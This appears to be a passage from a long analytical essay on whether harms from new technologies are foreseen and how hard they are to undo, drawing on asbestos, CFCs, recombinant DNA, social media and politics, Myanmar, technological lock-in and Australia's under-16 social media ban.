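Gee and Greenberg's account is a chapter in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 histories that the European Environment Agency published in 2001. The agency chose the cases from "well-known hazards" whose effects scientists already understood. In all 14, governments and others had once wrongly regarded something as harmless. Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs, for example, and Greenberg had helped to set up the first British register of mesothelioma cases.

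The editors knew this was one-sided. They asked industry representatives for cases in which governments had taken precautions against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received none they thought suitable. The people who recommended a booklet of about 25 examples declined the editors' invitation to submit its strongest half-dozen.

A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added nine more health hazards, including leaded petrol, and concluded that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier on all nine. Some of the advisers who helped choose its cases belonged to the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, who helped establish the dangers of asbestos. This does not make the histories inaccurate, but people looking for ignored warnings chose them, so it is unsurprising that they contain ignored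 warnings.

The second volume also includes a review of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not real. Their list breaks down as follows:

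| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precautions. They are right that critics had exaggerated. One book still dismissed the threat to the ozone layer as late as 1994. But their count of four false alarms depends heavily on how they define one. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, the total would be 36, or 41% of the list. The four also exclude 11 cases without regulation, among them the mistaken fears that coffee causes pancreatic cancer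 and that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. The flavouring monosodium glutamate is listed as a real risk, although the US food regulator classes it as generally safe.

One of the four false alarms suggests that precautions can themselves do harm. In 1976, after an influenza outbreak at an army base, American officials feared a return of the 1918 strain and set out to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when doctors noticed a rare paralysing illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them, several times the usual rate. At a rate of one in 100,000, a trial of 3,000 people would have had about a 3% chance of including even one case. Stoto (2002), in *The precautionary principle and emerging biological risks*, compares the episode with the early spread of HIV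 through donated blood and finds that health officials tend either to take full-scale action or to do nothing.

### Technologies that did not do the expected harm

A list of disasters cannot show how often technologies do lasting harm that nobody foresaw, because it omits the technologies that did no such harm. Five harmful cases would be 10% of 50 technologies but 0.5% of 1,000. Nobody has a satisfactory list of the technologies it omits, and it is unclear how to count them, since a car could be one technology or several hundred.

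Counts of harmful technologies can also be too low, because any list of harmless ones will include some whose harms have not appeared yet, especially among recent technologies. A historian in 1890 would have listed asbestos as harmless, and Lovelock in effect did the same with CFCs in 1973.

Scientists had serious fears about recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms, but those fears did not come true. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Others feared that such experiments would spread antibiotic resistance or create new diseases. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked researchers everywhere to pause some of these experiments, and researchers largely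 complied.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume gene-splicing experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Researchers would do riskier experiments in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and would not do the most dangerous experiments at all. The US government issued similar rules in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. In one test, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus was. Half a century later, no known epidemic of the kind people feared has occurred.

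The precautions agreed at Asilomar in 1975 may have prevented the harm that scientists feared from recombinant DNA experiments. But laboratories went on to do an enormous number of these experiments under much looser rules without causing such harm, so the fear was probably exaggerated. The pause did little damage, and starting with strict rules and relaxing them later was a sensible response to what people knew at the time. Asilomar is a limited guide to the effects of wide use, because the participants were concerned mainly with laboratory accidents and deliberately left aside most questions about what society would do with the technology.

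Nuclear power did harm, but much less than many people had feared. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the Chernobyl disaster with American coal power. The accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and, by the estimate the article uses, will cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. Some estimates for Chernobyl are several times higher, but at that rate coal would still kill more people within a few years.

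Critics of precaution conclude that fear of nuclear power left the United States dependent on more dangerous fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that reactor construction declined mainly for economic reasons. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, electricity companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors. Hansen and Tickner are probably right about the initial decline, but public fear may have made later reactors harder to build.

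A count of unforeseen effects should include benefits as well. Chemists introduced aspirin as a painkiller in 1899, and doctors learned only decades later that it could help prevent second heart attacks. When engineers built the first laser in 1960, people joked that it was a solution looking for a problem, but lasers now carry most of the world's internet traffic through glass fibres.

Recombinant DNA research also had an unforeseen benefit. For years doctors had treated children who were not growing properly with a hormone extracted from the brains of dead people. In 1985 they discovered that some batches had infected patients with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. By then genetically modified bacteria could make the hormone without human tissue, and American regulators approved this version the same year. Nobody at Asilomar could have cited this benefit as a reason to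 continue the research, because nobody yet knew that the extracted hormone could transmit the disease.

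## What did social media do to democratic politics, and who saw it coming?

Social media, the argument's usual example, is harder to judge than CFCs or asbestos. Chemists can measure ozone and doctors can diagnose mesothelioma, but researchers still disagree about how much social media has changed politics. The example supports the argument only if the harm happened and the people who built and adopted the platforms did not expect it.

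### Expectations before 2016

At first many people thought social media would strengthen democracy. Protesters used it to organise in Iran in 2009 and during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia at the end of 2010 and spread across the Arab world. Observers credited the platforms with giving democratic activists essential tools (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*). Wael Ghonim, a Google employee whose Facebook page helped to start the Egyptian protests, said in 2011 that the way to liberate a society was to give it the internet. By 2015, when a former general ruled Egypt, Ghonim was telling audiences he had been wrong.

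The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein published a warning, *Republic.com*, in 2001, three years before Facebook existed. He argued that the internet would let people see only the topics and opinions they had chosen, and that like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk mainly to one another. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that software was now making this choice for people. He had noticed that his conservative friends no longer appeared in his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberals.

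Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, was more worried about governments. In *The Net Delusion*, he argued that authoritarian rulers would watch their opponents and spread propaganda on the same platforms that protesters used. The book's timing looked unfortunate because it came out in January 2011, the month Tunisia's president fled.

In a 2018 blog post, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote that she had "predicted 2016 in 2014", in a book chapter published in 2015. She had foreseen a method that critics later accused political campaigns of using, but this is much less than predicting the events of 2016. In the chapter, she explained that as models of behaviour improved, they would need less and less information about a person to predict what that person would buy or how they would vote. She also asked what would happen to institutions if people in power could know the likely result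 of an election in advance. But she mainly expected people to become more alike, with groups enforcing their norms more tightly, and the passages she quotes do not mention polarisation, false news or foreign propaganda.

### The allegations about 2016

In June 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union, and in November the United States elected Donald Trump. Both results surprised most commentators, and many of them blamed social media. They alleged that false news stories had misled voters, that Russian accounts posing as Americans had swayed them, that campaigns had used personal data to find and target persuadable people, and that the platforms' algorithms had been dividing the public for years. Days after the American election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that false news on his platform had influenced the result. He later said he regretted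 the remark.

The allegation about personal data centred on Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and had worked for Trump's campaign. In a 2018 article for BBVA OpenMind, Bryson wrote of "increasing evidence" that targeting swing voters had changed the results of both the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. Later evidence did not support this. Britain's data protection regulator, whose investigation she had cited, reported in 2020 that the company had not worked on the referendum beyond some early enquiries and had used mostly well-known methods.

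False stories circulated, including one that the Pope had endorsed Trump, but the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow estimated in 2017 that the average American adult had read and remembered only one or perhaps several of them. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, looked for a more general effect on people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. They questioned one group of Americans five times around the 2020 election and another seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and tracked how long more than 1,600 of them spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. Heavier use of any of the four platforms was not associated with worse judgement. The study is correlational and could miss harm to a small group who see most of the false stories, but it is evidence against a large effect on ordinary users.

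Eady and colleagues estimate that posts from the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, appeared in the feeds of 32 million American Twitter users in the eight months before the 2016 election. The researchers collected the feeds of 1,496 users who answered surveys in April 2016 and again shortly before the vote. One per cent of these users received 70% of the Russian posts, and strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month before the vote, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

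Users who received more of the Russian posts did not measurably change their opinions or votes. The central estimate is that the posts reduced Trump's vote among Twitter users by 0.18 of a percentage point, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Only about a fifth of adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among its users would be roughly 0.16 points across the electorate. Even if all those voters had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, they would have changed the margin by only a third of a point. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Clinton would have needed that state along with Michigan and Pennsylvania to win the election.

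The study did not randomly assign exposure to the Russian posts, so it cannot establish cause and effect. It also leaves out other platforms, the Democratic Party emails that Russian hackers stole and newspapers covered at length, and any loss of trust in elections after the campaign was discovered. Still, Russian tweets and Cambridge Analytica probably did little to decide either vote. The broader allegation, that ordinary use of the platforms was making democracies angrier and more divided, does not depend on whether they did.

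### Experiments on users

There is a lot of research on this broader allegation, and it is mostly unfavourable to the platforms. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) collected 496 articles. In most of the articles that measured each outcome, heavier users of digital media trusted institutions less, were more polarised and were more favourable to populists. They also took part in politics more and tended to know more about it. The harmful associations were more common in established democracies, and the helpful ones in emerging democracies. In Malaysia, for example, internet access reduced support for an authoritarian government.

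Only 24 of the articles had designs that could separate cause from correlation, though their results were mostly in the same direction. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for 13 of the 354 results that the review compared, and journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. The review's search ended in September 2021, before the largest experiments were published.

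The most direct experiment is to pay people to stop using a platform. Allcott and three other economists did this with Facebook before the 2018 American midterm elections. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger version, run before the next presidential election, that compared people who stayed off for six weeks with people who stayed off for one.

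Other researchers kept people on the platforms but changed what they saw. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 election. In one, Andrew Guess and his colleagues replaced users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another, which cut the posts users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

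Two groups have since run experiments on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one.

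The table gives some results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ. A shift of 0.16 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 56th percentile.

| Experiment | Participants | Length | Effect on polarisation | Other political effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and others: leaving Facebook, 2018 | About 1,700 | 4 weeks | Fell by 0.16 SD on a combined index | Knew less about the news |
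| Allcott and colleagues: leaving Facebook or Instagram, 2020 | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Close to zero | Less online participation; possibly fewer votes for Trump |
| Guess and others: chronological feed, 2020 | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | None detected | None detected on main attitudes |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook*: fewer like-minded posts, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected | None detected |
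| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved on X, 2024 | 1,256 | 10 days | Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 with more | Not the subject of the study |
| Gauthier and colleagues: changing feeds on X, 2023 | 4,965 | 7 weeks | None detected | Switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 SD to the right; switching it off had no clear effect |

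The largest experiments found the smallest effects. Even in 2018, people who left Facebook became less divided over policy but did not clearly come to dislike the other party less. In 2020, leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump. Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024) put this result in the headline, but it missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

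The Meta experiment on chronological feeds tells us little about whether Facebook's normal algorithm divides people, because Meta changed the algorithm during the experiment. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures to show less misinformation around election day, when the experiment was about half over. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about a quarter. The random comparison is still valid, but for much of the period it compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

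Piccardi and colleagues targeted the suspected cause more precisely. They had a language model score each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as harmful if it expressed at least four. Moving these posts down the feed kept people from seeing about 91% of them. The researchers compare the resulting change in feeling to three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. That comparison slightly overstates the result, because the trend lasted and they measured the change only a day after the experiment ended. But the experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. Participants didn't use X measurably less, which suggests that a platform could show less hostility without losing much use.

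The study by Gauthier and colleagues may explain why Guess and his colleagues found no effect. Before the study, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who were not switched. Those switched also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and had less favourable views of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off moved the overall index of opinions by only 0.017 SD (95% range about −0.03 to 0.06). The experiment was large enough to detect a full reversal, and the researchers did not find one.

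Switching the algorithm on changed people's views, but switching it off for a different group did not change their views back. Nobody in the study went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back, and people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may react unusually to an algorithm. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but unrecorded factors may have caused it.

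The researchers also found a plausible mechanism. X's algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and those who switched to it began following conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo this, because the user still follows the same accounts. If the same thing happened on Facebook, a 2020 experiment that switched off its algorithm came years too late to measure the effect of switching it on. However, the result comes from one platform in one summer, when its algorithm favoured conservative posts. Users' party loyalty and dislike of the other side also did not change.

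### What an experiment on individuals leaves out

Someone who gives up Facebook for six weeks still lives in a country where most other people use it. Editors at her newspaper still write headlines that people will share, and her friends still tell her what they have read. As with the essay tool, comparing her with people who stayed on Facebook misses how widespread use affects the country as a whole.

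An experiment during the 2010 congressional elections gives an idea of how much a study can miss if it measures only direct effects. Researchers randomly assigned messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million American Facebook users. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the message led about 60,000 people to vote directly and about 280,000 more through their friends, so the direct effect was less than a fifth of the total. The researchers could estimate the indirect effect because they knew who was friends with whom and could check official voting records. They could not have used this method to trace an effect that passed through a newspaper or a political party.

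In 2018 Facebook changed its algorithm to favour posts that people commented on and shared, with the stated aim of bringing friends and family closer together. An internal report from 2019, which a former employee leaked in 2021, described how European political parties had reacted. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, because the new algorithm rewarded negative posts. Poles who never used Facebook could still encounter the more negative campaign, and an experiment that changed the feeds of a few thousand users would not have altered it.

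This explains how social media could have a large effect on society even though the experiments find small ones, but it doesn't prove that social media has had such an effect. The experiments would give the same results if there were no society-wide effect, and a claim that no experiment could contradict deserves some suspicion. The party's estimate is also a single party's account of itself.

Evidence about whole populations is mixed. Polarisation in the United States had been rising for decades before Facebook. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. They later found that dislike between parties had fallen since about 1980 in several rich countries, including Germany and Sweden, although people there use the same platforms. Social media is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of polarisation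 everywhere. It could still have contributed, since older people may have been watching television programmes that took their topics from the internet, and social media may do more damage in a country with only two large parties.

Comparisons between regions can capture some of the effects that pass from person to person. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the spread of fast mobile internet across 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. As it reached a region, people lost confidence in their government, and in Europe populist parties gained votes. But people also became more aware of corruption, and confidence fell only where the internet was uncensored, so some of the lost confidence may have been undeserved. The study also measured access to mobile internet, not use of social media in particular.

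Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe a study in Russia which found that social media increased violence against ethnic minorities, but only where nationalist feeling was already strong. The increase was greatest for attacks by several people, presumably because social media helped them find one another and organise.

### Myanmar

The gravest case is Myanmar, where in 2017 the army drove out much of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Under the old military government, a SIM card had cost hundreds of dollars, and about one person in a hundred used the internet. In 2014 foreign companies began selling SIM cards for about $1.50. By 2018 about 20 million people, over a third of the population, were using Facebook, and most of them used no other part of the internet. Nationalist monks, soldiers and ordinary users filled it with posts describing the Rohingya as invaders or animals.

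In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts in Myanmar, soldiers began killing villagers and burning their homes. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that an estimate of 10,000 deaths was conservative, and recommended that prosecutors investigate senior generals for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate, and the company's response "slow and ineffective". Facebook then published an assessment it had commissioned from BSR, which advises companies on human rights. BSR concluded that Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed.

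Facebook probably made it easier to turn the public against the Rohingya, but neither investigation could establish how many people would have died without it. Myanmar's army had driven out more than 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 more in the early 1990s, when hardly anyone in the country had a telephone. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues mention that extremists in Rwanda used radio to incite the massacre of the Tutsi minority in 1994. BSR acknowledged that nobody fully understood how posts led to violence, and that Facebook had also given people new freedom to speak after decades of censorship.

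Some people foresaw the danger. Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, met a Facebook vice-president in late 2013 to discuss hate speech in Myanmar. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on the platform and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the part that radio had played in Rwanda. According to Reuters, in early 2015 the company had just two people who could review posts in Burmese.

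Facebook was warned about the danger in Myanmar and did not heed the warning. The harm was also partly deliberate misuse, since the army ran secret propaganda accounts. The case counts against Collingridge's claim that people learn about a harm only once it has become expensive to fix. In 2013 few people in Myanmar were online, and hiring a hundred Burmese speakers would have cost Facebook very little. People who knew the country could see the danger without a trial, but no trial on American users would have revealed it, because it depended on a persecuted minority and a population with few other sources of news.

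### Which warnings were right

Morozov's warning about governments has held up best. The Russian campaign and the propaganda of Myanmar's army are both close to what he described, even if the Russian tweets changed few votes. Sunstein's and Pariser's warnings are better known but less well supported. People's contacts on social media tend to share their politics, but Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found several studies in which social media and search engines broadened the range of news people read. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content X's algorithm showed to Democrats, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds. Pariser would have expected the reverse, although the algorithm did favour activists from each user's own side.

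Following these warnings might not have helped. Showing people more opposing views, the obvious remedy for a filter bubble, had mixed results in two experiments reviewed by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues. It made people more polarised on Twitter, but doing it with news outlets on Facebook made them less hostile to the other party. A company that took Pariser's advice in 2011 could therefore have made things worse. People who warn about a new technology may be right that it will do harm but wrong about how, so even managers who listen to them may fix the wrong thing.

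Zuckerberg's remark in 2016 suggests that the people running Facebook had not expected it to damage democratic politics, whatever critics had written. Any damage it did was therefore unforeseen in the broad sense. The 2018 algorithm's effect on political parties is the most likely to have surprised everybody, because the company was trying to make the platform friendlier and learned of the problem from the parties.

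No one has proven that social media decided either vote in 2016, or that it explains much of the long rise in American polarisation. But people usually have these harms in mind when they cite social media as a precedent for AI. Myanmar and the Polish party are better examples, though Myanmar mainly supports the claim that companies ignore warnings, and the evidence from Poland is a single party's estimate.

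## What makes a widely used technology hard to undo?

Undoing a technology's effects can be easy, difficult, possible only over generations, or impossible. A company can switch off a feed's algorithm in an afternoon, but users may keep the habits and contacts they formed under it, as the experiments on X suggested.

Some changes are harder to undo than others, and some, such as deaths and extinctions, cannot be undone at all. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, customers complained, and the company brought the old drink back within three months. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 was harder, because the government had to alter junctions, signs and buses throughout the country. Reducing smoking in Britain has taken even longer. About 45% of adults smoked in 1974 and about 12% in 2023, after half a century of taxes, warnings and bans.

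The harm from a widely used technology is easier to undo when people can remove it and keep the technology. People kept using refrigerators without CFCs and cars without leaded petrol because chemists could replace one ingredient. Removing the harm is much harder when it comes from the same feature that people value.

### Rising returns to adoption

Many technologies become more useful to each user as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway gains more from a particular gauge when more of the lines it connects to use the same one.

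In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled how two technologies compete for users. In a simple version, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half of them have a taste for A and half for B. Each person also gains one point of benefit for every earlier user of the technology they choose.

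| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + earlier users of A | 8 + earlier users of B |
| Type S | 8 + earlier users of A | 10 + earlier users of B |

At first each type follows its own taste. But suppose that A happens to get ahead by three users, with eight to B's five. The next type S person would get 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 5 = 15 from B, so she chooses A as well. Her choice increases A's lead, which gives the next type S person an even stronger reason to do the same. Type R people already preferred A, so nobody chooses B again. If B had been the one to get three users ahead, it would have won in the same way. (At a lead of exactly two, one type is indifferent, and I assume here that its members follow their taste.)

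Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one at random, like a coin toss. On average it takes only nine people to reach a lead of three, and the order in which they happen to arrive determines which technology everyone after them chooses.

The better technology can lose this way. Suppose each earlier user of B adds two points to its value, while each earlier user of A still adds only one. There is a 1 in 8 chance that the first three people are all type R. If they are, they all choose A, and the next type S person also chooses A because it is worth 11 to him and B is worth only 10. After 100 people have chosen A, it is worth 110 to the next type R person. B would have been worth 208 to him if those 100 people had chosen it, but with no users it is worth only 8. Each person chose the technology that was worth more to them at the time.

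The model also shows why delay makes correction expensive. In the original version, when A leads by three, a government needs to pay the next type S person only slightly more than 1 point to choose B, and the market is open again. When A leads by 100, the first payment must exceed 98 points. Even if only type S people arrived from then on, the government would have to spend about 4,850 points to bring the lead down to two. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge an established technology, and that people's expectations about what others will choose can make this worse.

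The result depends on how much other users matter. If they could never add more than 2 points to a technology's value, type S people would go on choosing B however far it fell behind. The model also assumes that nobody can switch later or agree with others to switch together. Railways in the southern United States did both in 1886, when they moved the rails on about 11,500 miles of track over two days to bring them close to the gauge used in the north. Fairly few companies controlled the track, so they could agree on a date, which would be very hard for a hundred million separate users of a product.

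### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of this kind of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the inventors of the typewriter had arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned this layout because offices had it, so offices kept buying machines that typists already knew how to use. David wrote that a rival layout patented by August Dvorak in 1936 was considerably faster. He reported that in US Navy experiments during the 1940s, the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

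Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments had compared groups of typists in ways that favoured Dvorak's layout, and that Dvorak had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Typists who stayed with QWERTY then gained more from further training than those who had switched.

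Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about typing speed. IIASA, the research institute in Austria where Arthur wrote an early version of his paper, still presents QWERTY as an inefficient layout that won anyway. It also cites VHS videotape's victory over Betamax, but early VHS tapes could record for longer, which mattered more to many buyers than picture quality. There may be few clear cases in which a much worse product beat a better one by luck.

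They argue more broadly that if switching would gain more than it cost, somebody could usually make money by arranging it. A typewriter company, for example, could have offered free retraining. This is a good reason to doubt that people remain stuck for long with a product that serves them badly, but a weaker reason to doubt that harm to other people will persist. A driver who paid extra for unleaded petrol in 1960 would have received almost none of the benefit, so no oil company could have made much money by selling it to him. The argument about human-level AI also holds even if the established technology is no worse than its rivals, as long as people who discover a serious harm find it expensive to stop.

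### People who would leave if everyone did

Sometimes a technology harms its own users and they still do not leave. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much students would want if the other participants at their university had also been asked to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or want to receive, for all the participants to leave together, themselves included. Students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers could later make some of them a real offer and hold them to their answers.

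| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if others also receive a request to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user valued a campus without TikTok $24 more than the present one, and valued the present one $55 more than being the only person to leave. Being the only one off TikTok was about $79 worse than having nobody on campus use it. For Instagram, the difference was about $53. In Arthur's model, other people's choices make a technology more attractive. On these platforms, they also make being a non-user worse, so someone may join, and appear to value the platform highly, mainly to avoid being left out.

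The researchers call this a product market trap. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that 83% of the TikTok non-users in the experiment would pay something for everyone to leave. Among Instagram users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. The researchers found no such trap with navigation apps, which only 5% of students wanted to be rid of.

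Users' answers varied a good deal around these averages. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave, compared with only 46% of Instagram users. About half the students who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, and those who stayed may have disliked the platforms more than most. The researchers also promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and Instagram participants thought there was about a 45% chance that it would go ahead. Some of the researchers have since founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Even so, only a very unusual sample could explain why the same people wanted $55 to leave alone but would pay $24 for everyone to leave.

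### Australia's age limit

A government can try to get many people to leave a platform together, which individuals cannot arrange themselves. On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The law applies to ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, and punishes companies that fail to comply, not children or their parents.

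Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced the first results in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. The 4.7 million figure is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so it is a poor guide to how many children left the platforms. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is a better guide. The regulator surveyed over 4,000 parents and children around the start of the ban, and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. Between the surveys, the proportion of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%.

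Use fell less than account ownership, since people can watch videos without an account or borrow someone else's. SBS's *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, a South Korean news report on the ban, says use fell from 85.9% to 81.5% in the same government survey. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents over a similar period and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used a restricted platform.

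The companies had barely tried to remove social media from childhood, so these results are weak evidence that it is too entrenched to remove. Half the children who still had accounts said that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and another 18% said that it had checked and got their age wrong. Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* reports that eSafety began to concentrate on investigating five platforms in March and that Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September. Campaigners and Reddit have challenged the ban in Australia's High Court, which began hearing their case in November.

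If the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe also affects younger children, a partial ban may do little for anyone, because a child who leaves still has friends who stay. There are faint signs that the pressure to join is easing. The share of children who agreed that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. But the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%. Children also sent messages and played online games more often, so some had probably just moved their conversations elsewhere.

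Louise Holly, a health policy researcher in Geneva, says in Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) that nobody should have expected such habits to change in three months. The ban may also work mainly on children who have not joined yet. Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who first proposed it, told CBS News in *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* that part of the aim was to act before children were hooked. If so, a fair test would follow children who were nine when the ban began, rather than the 15-year-olds of 2026, and would take several years. Smoking declined in a similar way, partly because fewer teenagers took it up.

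### Money already spent and people with something to lose

Investment can entrench a technology even when its users gain nothing from others using it too. Suppose that electricity from a new coal-fired power station would cost $60 per megawatt-hour, half of it for construction and half for fuel and staff. Electricity from a cleaner plant would cost $40 in total. Before either is built, the cleaner plant is $20 cheaper. Once the coal plant exists, its owner cannot recover the construction money, so he compares $30 for running the old plant with $40 for replacing it. He keeps burning coal because it saves him $10 per megawatt-hour.

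This obstacle weakens as equipment wears out, which may take forty years for a power station. A government that can wait may need to do little more than forbid replacements. But owners often replace equipment one piece at a time, and each new piece has to fit the rest. Once a city has spread out along its motorways, it will be difficult to let them decay.

Investment also gives people a reason to defend the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that regulators often have to deal with a product after it is widely used and has gained businesses and political supporters committed to keeping it. The article also describes research on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that such interests affect what people are willing to believe. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch. People who live by fishing use this uncertainty to press governments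 to allow larger catches, so overfishing continues even under laws meant to stop it. This matters for premise 3 because early evidence of a new harm is usually uncertain.

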